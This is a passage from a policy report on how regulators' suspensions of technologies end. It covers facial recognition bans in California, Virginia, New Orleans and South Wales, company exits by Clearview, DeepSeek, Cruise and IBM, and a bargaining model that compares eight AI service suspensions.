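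Nobody had shown that the ban was unnecessary or harmful. The closest thing to an official finding is an analysis written after the ban had ended, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). Its findings supported keeping the ban. It reported that Senate staff had found no evidence that the ban significantly hampered police, and it concluded that the technology did not appear ready for even restricted use in investigations. It cited a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving.

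That analysis concerned a second attempt to renew the ban, a bill by Assemblymember Lori Wilson. The bill would have restored the ban for ten years, but the committee cut this to three so that legislators would review the technology sooner. It passed the Assembly in May 2023 with 41 votes, the minimum needed to pass in a chamber of 80. In September it too went to the inactive file, at the request of Senator Steve Glazer. LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023) records the request but gives no reason for it.

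Police opposition is part of the explanation. More than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed Wilson's bill. At a hearing in March 2023, a speaker for the Los Angeles County sheriff argued that police would need every available tool for the 2028 Olympics. Juan Alanis, a legislator and former police sergeant, said he could support restrictions but called a ban "a terrible idea". Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech* reports that when he asked how often the technology had helped police catch violent criminals or find missing people, the ACLU's representative pointed out that nobody had come to testify about that. She cited at least five Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match.

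People who wanted limits also disagreed about which ones. Phil Ting, who wrote the 2019 ban, no longer believed that a ban could pass. He instead proposed rules under which a match could not be the only reason for an arrest. Civil liberties groups feared that such rules would legitimise the technology, and his bill died in committee, as did a similar one in 2024. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024), in *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, welcomed the second defeat as a rejection of face surveillance. But the ban had expired by then, so the defeat left police body cameras with no statewide limits specific to facial recognition.

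The lapse did not necessarily lead police to use the technology, because several cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, had their own bans, and Axon, the best-known maker of body cameras, had declined to add facial recognition to its cameras. But police can get around a local ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that San Francisco's police may have done so in 2020 by having another agency run a search.

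### Virginia: a ban replaced by an accuracy test

Virginia's 2021 restriction had no sunset date. It barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a law expressly authorised it, so lifting the restriction required another law. The legislature passed one the next year, effective 1 July 2022. AP's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022) noted that the ban was only a year old.

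Legislators from both parties supported the change and regarded the 2021 law as temporary, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. So although Virginia had elected a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, this was not simply a new majority undoing the old one's work. The ACLU of Virginia replied that both parties had also supported the ban, and asked why the state was rushing to expand a practice that had proved unreliable and harmful.

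Supporters pointed to the law's safeguards. Senator Scott Surovell told Insurance Journal (2022) that police could use a match to develop a lead but needed other evidence before applying for a warrant. The law listed 14 permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a dead body. It banned real-time tracking of people in public and made misuse by an operator a crime.

It also set an accuracy requirement, which the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) described as the first of its kind in an American state. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software, had to have evaluated the algorithm. The algorithm then had to meet two conditions:

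- at least 98% "true positives" on one or more relevant NIST datasets;
- "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

Official summaries have made Virginia's accuracy requirement sound stricter than it was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, describes it as a score of at least 98% across all demographic groups. The statute required 98% on only one dataset and did not define how small a "minimal" variation between groups had to be. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, also noted that a single dataset was enough.

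A true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, not how often it wrongly suggests someone when the right person is absent. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the database contains the right person in 300 of them. Software that just passes Virginia's test finds about 294 of those 300. If it also offers a face in 5% of the other 700 searches, a rate invented for this example, it points police to the wrong person in 35 searches. The software would still pass, because the 98% requirement set no limit on false positives. A supplier can also raise the true positive rate by making the software accept weaker matches, which produces more false matches.

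False positives have also shown the largest differences between groups. NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that some people of colour were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be wrongly identified. Virginia's second condition might have excluded the worst of these algorithms, but only if officials applied it to false positives.

NIST tests algorithms under controlled conditions and mostly on clear pictures, as the researcher Clare Garvie has pointed out, but police often have a blurred or distant image. The score also covers only the software, not the officer who chooses a face from a list of candidates and decides how much checking to do.

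Virginia required police departments to publish yearly figures on their facial recognition searches and a state agency to analyse accuracy across demographic groups by November 2025. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) contains no such analysis, because no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024.

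The agency then surveyed 199 departments and got 154 usable replies. Three departments said they had used facial recognition after all. Two had withheld their figures to protect continuing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third had not known it had to report. Most of the others said they lacked the money or had never considered the technology, and only a few blamed the state's rules. Supporters had presented facial recognition as an important tool against crime, but hardly any department said it wanted the technology enough to pay for it. These answers are self-reported, and the first round of reporting had missed three users.

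The 2022 law also had a sunset date, 1 July 2026, when its permission lapsed and the earlier restriction returned. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as it stood on 17 July 2026, again bars campus police from buying or deploying the technology without express authorisation. The permission for local police had the same expiry date, so the old restriction should apply to them too. The 2021 restriction never covered the State Police, so the expiry seems to have removed their accuracy requirement without imposing a ban. They had stopped using their system in March 2024.

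A sunset date therefore favours whichever rule applies after it. In California that was unregulated use, and in Virginia it was the ban.

### New Orleans: exceptions, then another route

The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising sharply, it allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a picture to a state centre, where trained examiners would check any match, and the department had to report its searches to the council.

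Supporters of the change argued that detectives were short of staff and witnesses and needed every lead they could get. Opponents argued that false matches would mainly harm Black residents and that the council had no evidence the tool would reduce violence. Politico reported in 2023 that most searches in roughly the first year had found no match, that some of the matches were wrong, and that only one arrest had followed. Nearly all the searches concerned Black people. There were too few searches to measure the software's accuracy, but it had not yet contributed much to solving violent crime.

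Meanwhile, the police were using a second system. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a private non-profit with a large camera network, had been scanning faces in the street since early 2023. When a camera matched a passer-by to the group's watchlist, officers received an alert on their phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, and the police did not include them in their reports to the council. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April while the department checked whether they were lawful.

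The council had allowed searches that start with a crime and a picture of one suspect, but live alerts come from scanning everyone who walks past. The case for using them to fight crime is stronger than it was for the searches, because the alerts did lead to arrests. But the council had agreed to a narrow exception with outside examiners and reports, and officers received the alerts without either. Project NOLA could reasonably say that a rule for the police did not bind a private group, though that leaves open whether the police could act on its alerts. A ban that covered results from third parties, as California's did, would have left less room for argument.

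### South Wales: a return with a test

South Wales Police began scanning crowds with live facial recognition in 2017. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force could resume using the technology if it fixed these defects, because the court did not find the technology itself unlawful.

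The force stopped its live deployments and announced in April 2023 that it would resume them. By then it had new policies on watchlists and locations, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, had tested the software for South Wales and London's Metropolitan Police. About 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds, and the laboratory counted how often the system recognised them. This test was much closer to street use than the one Virginia relied on.

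The results depend on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers who walked past. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. Differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant at that threshold. At lower thresholds, false alerts became more common and disproportionately affected Black people.

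Even at a rate of one in 6,000, a system using the larger watchlist would raise about ten false alerts if 60,000 people passed the camera. If ten people on the watchlist were among them, the system would find about nine. Roughly half the alerts would be wrong, and an officer would have to identify the errors in the street.

Police treated the result as evidence that the system was fair at 0.6 or above. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who had earlier studied the Metropolitan Police's trials, objected that the test had produced too few false alerts at those settings to support this. He is right about the statistics, since a handful of errors is too few to detect a moderate difference between groups, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups are treated equally. The result does support a narrower rule of keeping the threshold at 0.6 or higher. But a force can lower the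 threshold to get more matches, so the finding protects people only as long as police follow that rule.

No court or regulator had to approve the return, and the force in effect judged its own compliance. But it had to answer a published list of defects, and critics could dispute its answer because the laboratory's numbers were public.

### What makes a reversal quiet

| Ending | Finding on the original problem | Public reason for ending the stop | Reporting afterwards |
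|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | None required | None; the renewal bill stalled | None |
| Virginia, 2022 | None on the year of the ban; an accuracy test for future use | Sponsors' case for investigative use | Yearly, with exceptions for investigations |
| New Orleans, 2022 | None required | Violent crime | To the council, but police left out live alerts |
| South Wales, 2023 | A test for bias and new policies, after a court named the defects | The force's claim to have met the ruling | Public test report and deployment records |

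California's reversal was the quietest because it required no action. Legislators who vote to repeal a ban may have to defend their votes, but the senators who did not vote on Bradford's bill left no reason on the record. Such silence is not unusual in California. In August 2026 the Assembly's majority leader stopped a bill to regulate police number-plate cameras before its final vote, and CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) could give no clear reason for it.

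A reporting duty makes a reversal more visible only if someone checks the reports against another source. In Virginia, a survey found three users missing from the official reports, and in New Orleans, journalists had to uncover the live alerts. Virginia's reporting duty expired on 1 July 2026, together with the permission to use facial recognition. A department that kept using it after that date would violate the restored restriction but would no longer have to publish the figures that might reveal the violation.

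## When the company leaves instead of complying

Legislators ended the suspensions in California and Virginia, but a company can also end one by withdrawing. The service may then stay unavailable, but nobody carries out the remedies. Some are no longer needed, such as age checks in a country where the service has no users. Deletion still matters as much as before, because the company can keep the data it has already collected, and it has less reason to comply when it no longer needs the authority's approval to win back customers.

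### Clearview in Canada

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube and converts each face into a set of measurements. When a customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of someone, the software finds matching photographs and provides links to the pages they came from.

In early 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec began a joint investigation of Clearview AI. Clearview told them that it would stop offering its service in Canada in response to the investigation, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020). The commissioners had not yet ordered it to stop anything. Clearview indefinitely suspended its last contract in the country, which was with the national police, the RCMP.

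The commissioners continued their investigation because Clearview's departure had not settled whether it would stop collecting Canadians' photographs or delete the ones it had. In February 2021 they found that the company had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada, and delete those it already held. Clearview replied that it had already stopped serving Canada and that the other two steps were unjustified and impossible. In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners issued binding orders requiring much the same steps.

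The claim of impossibility is partly true. A photograph doesn't show where the person in it lives, and Clearview's software collects faces without regard to location, so no filter could find every British Columbian in the database. But in litigation in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop acquiring Illinois residents' faces and to keep its clients from searching those it held. When the British Columbia commissioner asked about those measures, Clearview said it could not do anything similar for his province but did not explain why.

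His order therefore required only "best efforts" to stop collecting and to delete. Clearview objected that this was too vague and that the commissioner had not said whether the Illinois measures would be enough. The objection was partly fair, since a company facing such an order can't easily tell when it has done enough. But the commissioner could hardly be more exact while Clearview, the only party that knew what the software could do, refused to explain.

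### What the Canadian courts decided

Clearview challenged all three orders. The fullest ruling so far is *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, in which the Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed the company's appeal on 18 February 2026. Clearview had argued that a province can regulate a foreign company only while it is active there, and that a business must be free to leave a place whose rules it dislikes.

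Justice Iyer, writing for all three judges, treated the periods before and after July 2020 separately. Before then, Clearview was doing business in the province, and a regulator can still make orders about that conduct after the company has gone, including orders that restrict its future activities. She also noted that the timing suggested the investigation had caused the departure. In her view, the evidence before the commissioner showed that the departure was temporary, so it was reasonable to forbid Clearview from offering a service it had already withdrawn.

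Clearview had no clients in British Columbia after July 2020, but it kept collecting images of faces there. Its database grew from about three billion images to 30 billion by 2023. Clearview's claim that it could not exclude British Columbia from its collection hurt its case. The judge reasoned that if this was true, access to the province was essential to Clearview's business, and that gave the province a strong enough connection to regulate the company.

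Clearview warned that by this logic a single photograph of one British Columbian would bring any company in the world under the province's law. Iyer answered that the case concerned the systematic collection of faces for sale, not incidental contact. That distinction is reasonable when applied to Clearview, whose collection is far from incidental, but it gives little guidance to a company that collects less.

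| Province | Latest ruling | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026 | Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal; the request was still pending in early June |
| Alberta | Court of King's Bench upheld the order in May 2025 but found parts of the privacy law unconstitutional | How the province will replace those parts |
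| Quebec | The court partly granted Clearview's request for confidentiality in March 2025 | The challenge to the order itself |

The dates for the last appeal come from the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), and the information on the position in Quebec comes from the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

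Clearview lost its case in Alberta despite winning one of its arguments. Torys' *L'affaire Clearview en Alberta* (2025) explains that the company had claimed the province's reading of its privacy law violated freedom of expression. The judge agreed that the law's consent requirement was too broad for the internet, according to the radio station CKOM. But Alberta also requires a reasonable purpose for using personal information, with or without consent. The commissioners had found that mass identification and surveillance for profit was not a reasonable purpose, so Clearview still could not use the faces it had collected, as the legal magazine Slaw points out.

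When the Court of Appeal called the British Columbia order enforceable, it was answering the complaint that the order was vague, and meant that the words "best efforts" were clear enough to enforce. The judges did not explain how a Canadian province would make an American company search its servers and delete photographs. More than five years passed between Clearview's departure and the ruling, and the judgment records no deletion in that time.

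### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot 20 days to explain what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to the Garante's *AI* (2025). The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

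On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) treats it as beyond doubt that DeepSeek did so.

DeepSeek's claim that it had never entered the Italian market had some support. Under the GDPR's preamble, a website does not count as an offer to Europeans merely because they can open it, and DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English. But its app had been in the Italian app stores until the company removed it, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

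On the day of the order, the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website was open and existing users could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it attributed to cyberattacks. Some people who had already installed the app said it still worked, according to Dataconomy's *The first stone* (2025). The Garante had addressed its order to the two companies and did not tell app stores or internet providers to block anything. The only visible change for Italians was therefore the app's removal from the stores, which DeepSeek had done before the order.

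This order made a return less likely than the one against ChatGPT had. The Garante imposed the restriction urgently, before finishing its inquiry, but called it "definitive" and listed no steps that would end it. DeepSeek could work out some of them from the violations: a full privacy notice, a stated legal basis for each use of data, safeguards for data stored in China, and a representative in the EU whom users and authorities could contact. The Garante could still have turned these into a list with deadlines, as it did for OpenAI, but the list would have been of little use because DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it.

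The block was still in force in March 2026. The Garante can probably take its inquiry to a final decision because DeepSeek has no EU office, and the rule that moved OpenAI's case to Ireland applies only to companies established in the EU. The Garante warned of fines and criminal penalties in its order, but it would have to collect any fine from companies in Hangzhou and Beijing.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, ran a separate case over whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments on those warnings. This did not lift the privacy block, but it does weaken the idea that DeepSeek ignores Italian authorities, as does the company's cooperation with South Korea's privacy regulator. Clearer warnings are an easy change to a web page, whereas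 the Garante objected to how the company handled data from the moment users typed it.

The block did not help Italians who had already used DeepSeek. The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing these users' data but did not specifically order them to delete it, and the prompts the users had typed were already in China.

### How Cruise's suspension ended

Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, lost its permits to run cars without a driver in California on 24 October 2023. Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had been involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited safety and the company's failure to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

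The California DMV set a condition for lifting Cruise's suspension but no end date. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said there was "no set time" for the suspension. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the department gave Cruise the steps for reinstatement and would not approve an application until it was satisfied that the company had completed them.

During 2024, Cruise returned cars to public roads with a person at the wheel, first in Phoenix and then in other cities, and in September it announced a small return to the San Francisco Bay Area. This did not require the DMV to lift any part of its suspension, which had never covered Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver. Cruise had stopped that testing itself after the suspension. It still did not have its driverless permits back when GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, more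 than 13 months after the DMV suspended them.

The suspension was probably a contributing cause of that decision but not the main one. GM (2024) attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand the service and to growing competition, and did not mention California. A company has reasons not to blame its own safety record, but the figures support GM's financial explanation. Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 against less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by restructuring. Ford and Volkswagen had also closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, though it had not been suspended.

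But the competition GM cited was partly a result of the suspension. Cruise could not carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California for over a year, while its rival Waymo expanded into more cities. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* also described the market as full of "reputational pitfalls" for GM. A profitable Cruise would very likely have worked through the DMV's steps, but the suspension made it harder to justify another year of spending on a business that was losing this much.

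### IBM's narrower exit

IBM voluntarily stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020, two days before Amazon announced its moratorium. In a letter to Congress, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that IBM no longer offered the software and opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Many people took this to mean that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business.

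The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, reported that in 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home Office. The system was to match fingerprints, and later faces, for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system compares a suspect's picture with a database and can't take in video, so police can't use it to scan a crowd.

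IBM was right about the wording of its promise. It had given up "general purpose" software, and a system built for one government department is not general purpose. But one of the main public concerns in 2020 was that the software misidentified Black people more often, which can happen as easily when police search for a single suspect as when they scan a street. Because the promise was voluntary, no regulator had asked IBM at the time which products it covered, and IBM could decide that itself three years later.

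### When leaving is good enough

An authority can count an exit as a success if the harm depended on the company's presence. Cruise's driverless taxis could injure people in San Francisco only while driving there, so once GM ended the service, the DMV had protected the public from those cars at least as well as a list of remedies would have. But the agency lost the chance to learn whether its conditions would have made the cars safe, which would have been useful for judging other companies' cars.

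Clearview's exit ended Canadian police searches of its database, and the orders make it risky for the company to offer the service there again. But leaving did not stop the collection of faces, which never depended on having Canadian clients. Clearview also works for US Customs and Border Protection, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*, so a search by American border officials could still turn up a photograph that someone posted in Vancouver. The commissioners were right not to close the investigation when the company left.

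DeepSeek's supposed absence from Italy achieved less than either, because its website was still serving Italians on the day the company's denial that it operated there led to the order. An authority should count a company as having left only after checking from inside the country that the service no longer works. This would require only a test account and an afternoon, and the Garante made an equivalent check on the first day.

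A company's exit can also move a harm to another supplier. DeepSeek publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so people in Italy can still use them through other companies. This helps if the concern is that DeepSeek sends people's data to China, because another company can run the model in Europe, but it wouldn't address concerns about what the model itself can do.

Most of the obligations that remain after a company leaves are ones that an authority can enforce at home. British Columbia can punish Clearview for selling there again, and police forces know that the service is prohibited. A finding against an absent company may also help people who sue it, and Biometric Update reports that a Canadian class action against Clearview has been revived. Deletion abroad is much harder to enforce, but the obligation is still fair. Clearview complains that one trial service would put it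 under the province's control forever, but this is unpersuasive because the company kept the photographs. It can end most of the dispute by showing the commissioner what it can delete.

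## Which designs gave regulators leverage

The Garante stopped both ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy. OpenAI changed its service within a month, but the companies behind DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied to them. They responded differently partly because of what each stood to lose by refusing. A simple model of the choice to comply or refuse helps explain which features of a suspension give an authority leverage, meaning the ability to obtain changes the company would not otherwise make.

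### A simple bargaining model

A suspended company can comply, wait or leave. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of complying.
- *m* is what the company loses each day it is suspended.
- *T* is the number of days it expects to wait if it refuses.
- *V* is the value to the company of staying in the market.

Suppose a company that complies returns at once, while one that waits returns after T days without changing anything. If returning is worth V, complying costs C, and each day of suspension costs m, then complying is worth V − C, waiting is worth V − mT, and leaving is worth nothing. Complying is better than waiting when C is less than mT. Leaving is better than complying when C exceeds V, but waiting is still better than leaving if mT is less than V.

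A hypothetical company would have to spend €2 million to comply and loses €100,000 a day while suspended. If it expects the suspension to last 30 days unless it complies, refusing would cost €3 million, so it complies and saves €1 million. If it instead expects a friendly minister to get the suspension lifted after 10 days, refusing would cost only €1 million, so it waits, even though the authority has asked for the same remedy. The break-even point is the compliance cost divided by the daily loss (C/m), or 20 days.

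An authority can gain leverage by asking for less, which lowers the company's cost of complying, or by cutting off more customers, which raises the company's losses during the suspension. It can also convince the company that it will not give up, so that the company expects a longer suspension. A sunset date reduces this leverage because the company knows the longest it could have to wait. The Garante's first ChatGPT order had such a limit until the board confirmed the order on 8 April 2023.

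DeepSeek probably lost almost nothing by waiting after the Italian order, since its website stayed open and the Garante had not told anyone to block it. Cruise, by contrast, could not carry passengers in driverless cars in California without its permits. But its owner had come to doubt that the business was worth keeping, so the value of resuming service was too low for the suspension to produce compliance.

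The calculation changes where the authority accepts promises. Suppose the invented company could also return by sending a letter that costs €100,000 to prepare, without making the €2 million repair. It would save €1.9 million. If the authority later discovered this, it could impose a second suspension costing the company €3 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is only €300,000. The repair becomes the cheaper choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds about 63%. The power to reimpose a suspension therefore gives the authority little leverage unless it is likely to find the breach and act on it.

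### What the model leaves out

In the model, the company has only the suspended market, but remedies often spread to other markets. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI's January curb on editing pictures of real people applied to all users of X, including paying ones. A broader remedy can make compliance more expensive if the company loses business elsewhere, or cheaper if one fix satisfies several governments.

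A concession can also set a precedent. The Cross-Border Data Forum recounts that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states were opening their own investigations while OpenAI negotiated with the Garante. They could ask for whatever OpenAI offered in Italy, which gave the company a reason to resist. But holding out could have led them to copy the stop order, so OpenAI also had a reason to settle.

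The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 set a precedent that also affected OpenAI, which limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model under pressure from the Trump administration even though the order concerned only Anthropic (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A government might therefore accept a modest remedy from one company because it also gains compliance from others in the industry.

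Reputational damage is hard to include in m because it doesn't accumulate evenly by the day. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing shortly before the suspension, and investors had last valued it at $965 billion. It was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute. A long fight with the Commerce Department could have cost it far more than lost subscriptions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

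An authority's leverage also depends on how much pressure it faces to lift the suspension. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, an argument that would have grown stronger each week. In Italy, people who had begun to use ChatGPT at work suddenly lost access to it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) notes that this could reduce their productivity, though nobody had reliable figures on how widely Italians used the chatbot. A company that sees this pressure growing has good reason to expect a shorter suspension.

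Suspensions that users can avoid complicate this further. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that Italian programmers could turn to rival tools and had several ways around the ChatGPT ban. Rival tools make a suspension easier on the public but harder on the company, which may lose those users permanently. Circumvention also makes a suspension easier on the public, but it helps the company keep its users.

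### Comparing the design features

The table compares eight suspensions on six features. A chokepoint is something that users need in order to reach the product and that the authority can close, such as an app store or a national network. Durability refers to what later evidence showed about the remedy, not how long access lasted.

| Case | Specific list | Deadlines | Outside verification before return | Reimposition power | Penalties or duties after lifting | Control of a chokepoint | Time to lifting | Durability of the remedy |
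|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Yes | Yes | No | Stated | Fine, which a court annulled | No; OpenAI went offline itself | 29 days | Good for notices and tools; campaign failed |
| Meta AI training, Brazil | Yes, in Meta's plan | Yes, to prove compliance | Of the plan only | Implied; order only suspended | Investigation continued | No | 59 days | Teenagers' data stayed excluded; the rest is unknown |
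| DeepSeek, South Korea | Yes, four days before return | Yes | Partial | Not stated | Legal duty to finish the remedy | Yes, app stores | 72 days | Notice and opt-out in place; deletion unverified |
| Grok, Indonesia | No | No | No; tests promised later | Stated | None announced | Yes, national block | 22 days | Mixed |
| Grok, Malaysia | No | No | No | Not stated | Legal action announced | Yes, national block | 12 days | Mixed |
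| Grok, Philippines | No | No | Officials claimed a check but gave no results | Not stated | None announced | Yes, national block | 5 days | Mixed |
| Fable 5, United States | Not until lifting | No | Yes, by a government testing centre | Not stated | None announced | Yes, the developer's servers and cloud partners | 18 days | Reported jailbreak blocked; wider effect unknown |
| DeepSeek, Italy | No | No | No return to verify | No lifting yet | Fines threatened | No | Still in force in March 2026 | No known remedy |

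**Lists and deadlines** are associated more with real change than with a fast return. The three suspensions with a specific list of required measures lasted 29 to 72 days, while the four that ended without one lasted 5 to 22. The list did not necessarily cause the delay. ChatGPT was back 17 days after the Garante's order of 11 April, which listed the measures, and the South Korean regulator spent most of its ten weeks investigating. Authorities that know exactly which changes they want are probably also more willing to wait for them.

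A list of demands lets a regulator identify a breach later. The Garante could fine OpenAI over the information campaign because the list specified the media and the date. Malaysia's regulator had asked for "effective safeguards", so it would first have had to argue about what counted as effective. In *ChatGPT* (2023), the statement announcing the list, the Garante also reserved the right to check OpenAI's new legal basis and order further measures, so OpenAI knew that meeting the listed demands would not end the case.

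The drawback of a list of required remedies is that a company may fix only what is on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Garante restricted the ChatGPT service, although part of its complaint concerned training that had already shaped the model. OpenAI could add every notice and form the Garante required without changing the model.

**Outside verification** has the strongest case in theory, because a company can't return just by sending a letter. The evidence is thinner, since only the Fable 5 case included a technical test by an outside body before the full return, and the published result covered one jailbreak. That test shows that verification need not take months when the authority already has people who know how to test the product.

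Better evidence comes from cases where someone tested a remedy properly, whatever the timing. In South Korea, investigators discovered transfers of users' prompts that a privacy notice would not have revealed. In Italy, the Garante tested the chatbot Replika and found that a list of demands much like the one given to OpenAI had resulted in deficient age checks.

**Control of a chokepoint** is mainly associated with a fast return to service. Every suspension in the table that involved a chokepoint ended, most within about three weeks. The three governments that blocked Grok did not need xAI's compliance to do so, and the block gave xAI a reason to meet the conditions for lifting it. In Malaysia, that largely meant confirming that safeguards were in place. A chokepoint raises m but does not affect the quality of what the authority accepts in exchange.

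A chokepoint matters most when a company refuses to recognise the authority. OpenAI obeyed the Garante without being blocked, so a chokepoint would have added little leverage. With DeepSeek in Italy, it could have given the company a stronger reason to comply, although a company that sees little value in the Italian market might still have left.

**Reimposition power** is difficult to judge because no authority in the table is known to have used it. Indonesia threatened to reimpose its suspension more clearly than its neighbours did, but its users got the same chatbot. OpenAI missed the campaign deadline even though the Garante could suspend ChatGPT again, presumably because it did not expect another national shutdown over the advertising campaign. The threat of a smaller sanction, such as stopping new registrations until the campaign had run, might have been more believable.

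**Penalties after lifting** have a weak record so far. The Garante's fine came 19 months after the suspension, and a court overturned it. Malaysia's regulator had appointed solicitors to start proceedings, as The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* reported, but it lifted the block without waiting for a ruling. South Korea's approach looks more useful, because a legal duty to finish the remedy means the regulator does not have to prove the original violation again.

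Brazil's regulator partly lifted its suspension but kept teenagers' data off limits, an approach that none of the six features covers. Meta got most of what it wanted, and the regulator kept its leverage over the unresolved part. When remedies are slow or difficult, this seems better than lifting the whole suspension and threatening to reimpose it, though one case can't show how well it would work elsewhere.

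### Evidence from competition law

For decades, competition authorities have issued temporary orders, called interim measures, while they investigate companies. To issue one, they usually have to show that the company probably broke the law and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm.

The OECD background note *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022) supports the idea that interim orders give regulators leverage. A company under investigation may gain by dragging out talks about remedies. An interim order makes delay less attractive because it can damage the company's reputation and gives the company a better idea of how the case might end. The authority also has to do much of its investigating early, so it enters the talks knowing more. The South Korean regulator fits this description well, whereas the governments that blocked Grok seem to have relied mostly on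 pressure.

*Diagnosing the Decline of Interim Measures in EU Competition Law* concludes that the European Commission's interim measures were generally effective. The Commission has nevertheless almost stopped using them, which the article attributes to slow procedures, strict standards of evidence and institutional caution. Their success could partly reflect how the Commission chose its cases, since an authority that acts only when its evidence is very good should succeed more often than one that acts within days of a scandal.

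The OECD note also gives reasons for that caution. An authority has to monitor its order and perhaps defend it in court, where the order may be suspended in the meantime. Losing can also damage the authority's main case. A wrong order may hurt its reputation more than failing to act. A company that expects a court to intervene will lower its estimate of T, so a weak legal case reduces leverage even before a judge rules.

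The note summarises an economic model by Caminade, Chapsal and Penglase for deciding when to act. In the model's simplest form, an authority should consider an order when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*, where *q* is the probability that the conduct is unlawful, *H* is the irreparable harm if the authority wrongly holds back, and *W* is the irreparable harm if it wrongly intervenes. If *q* is 40%, the harm from holding back must be more than one and a half times the harm from intervening. The economists add a minimum value for *q*, so that an authority can't justify an order on a very weak case just because the possible harm is enormous.

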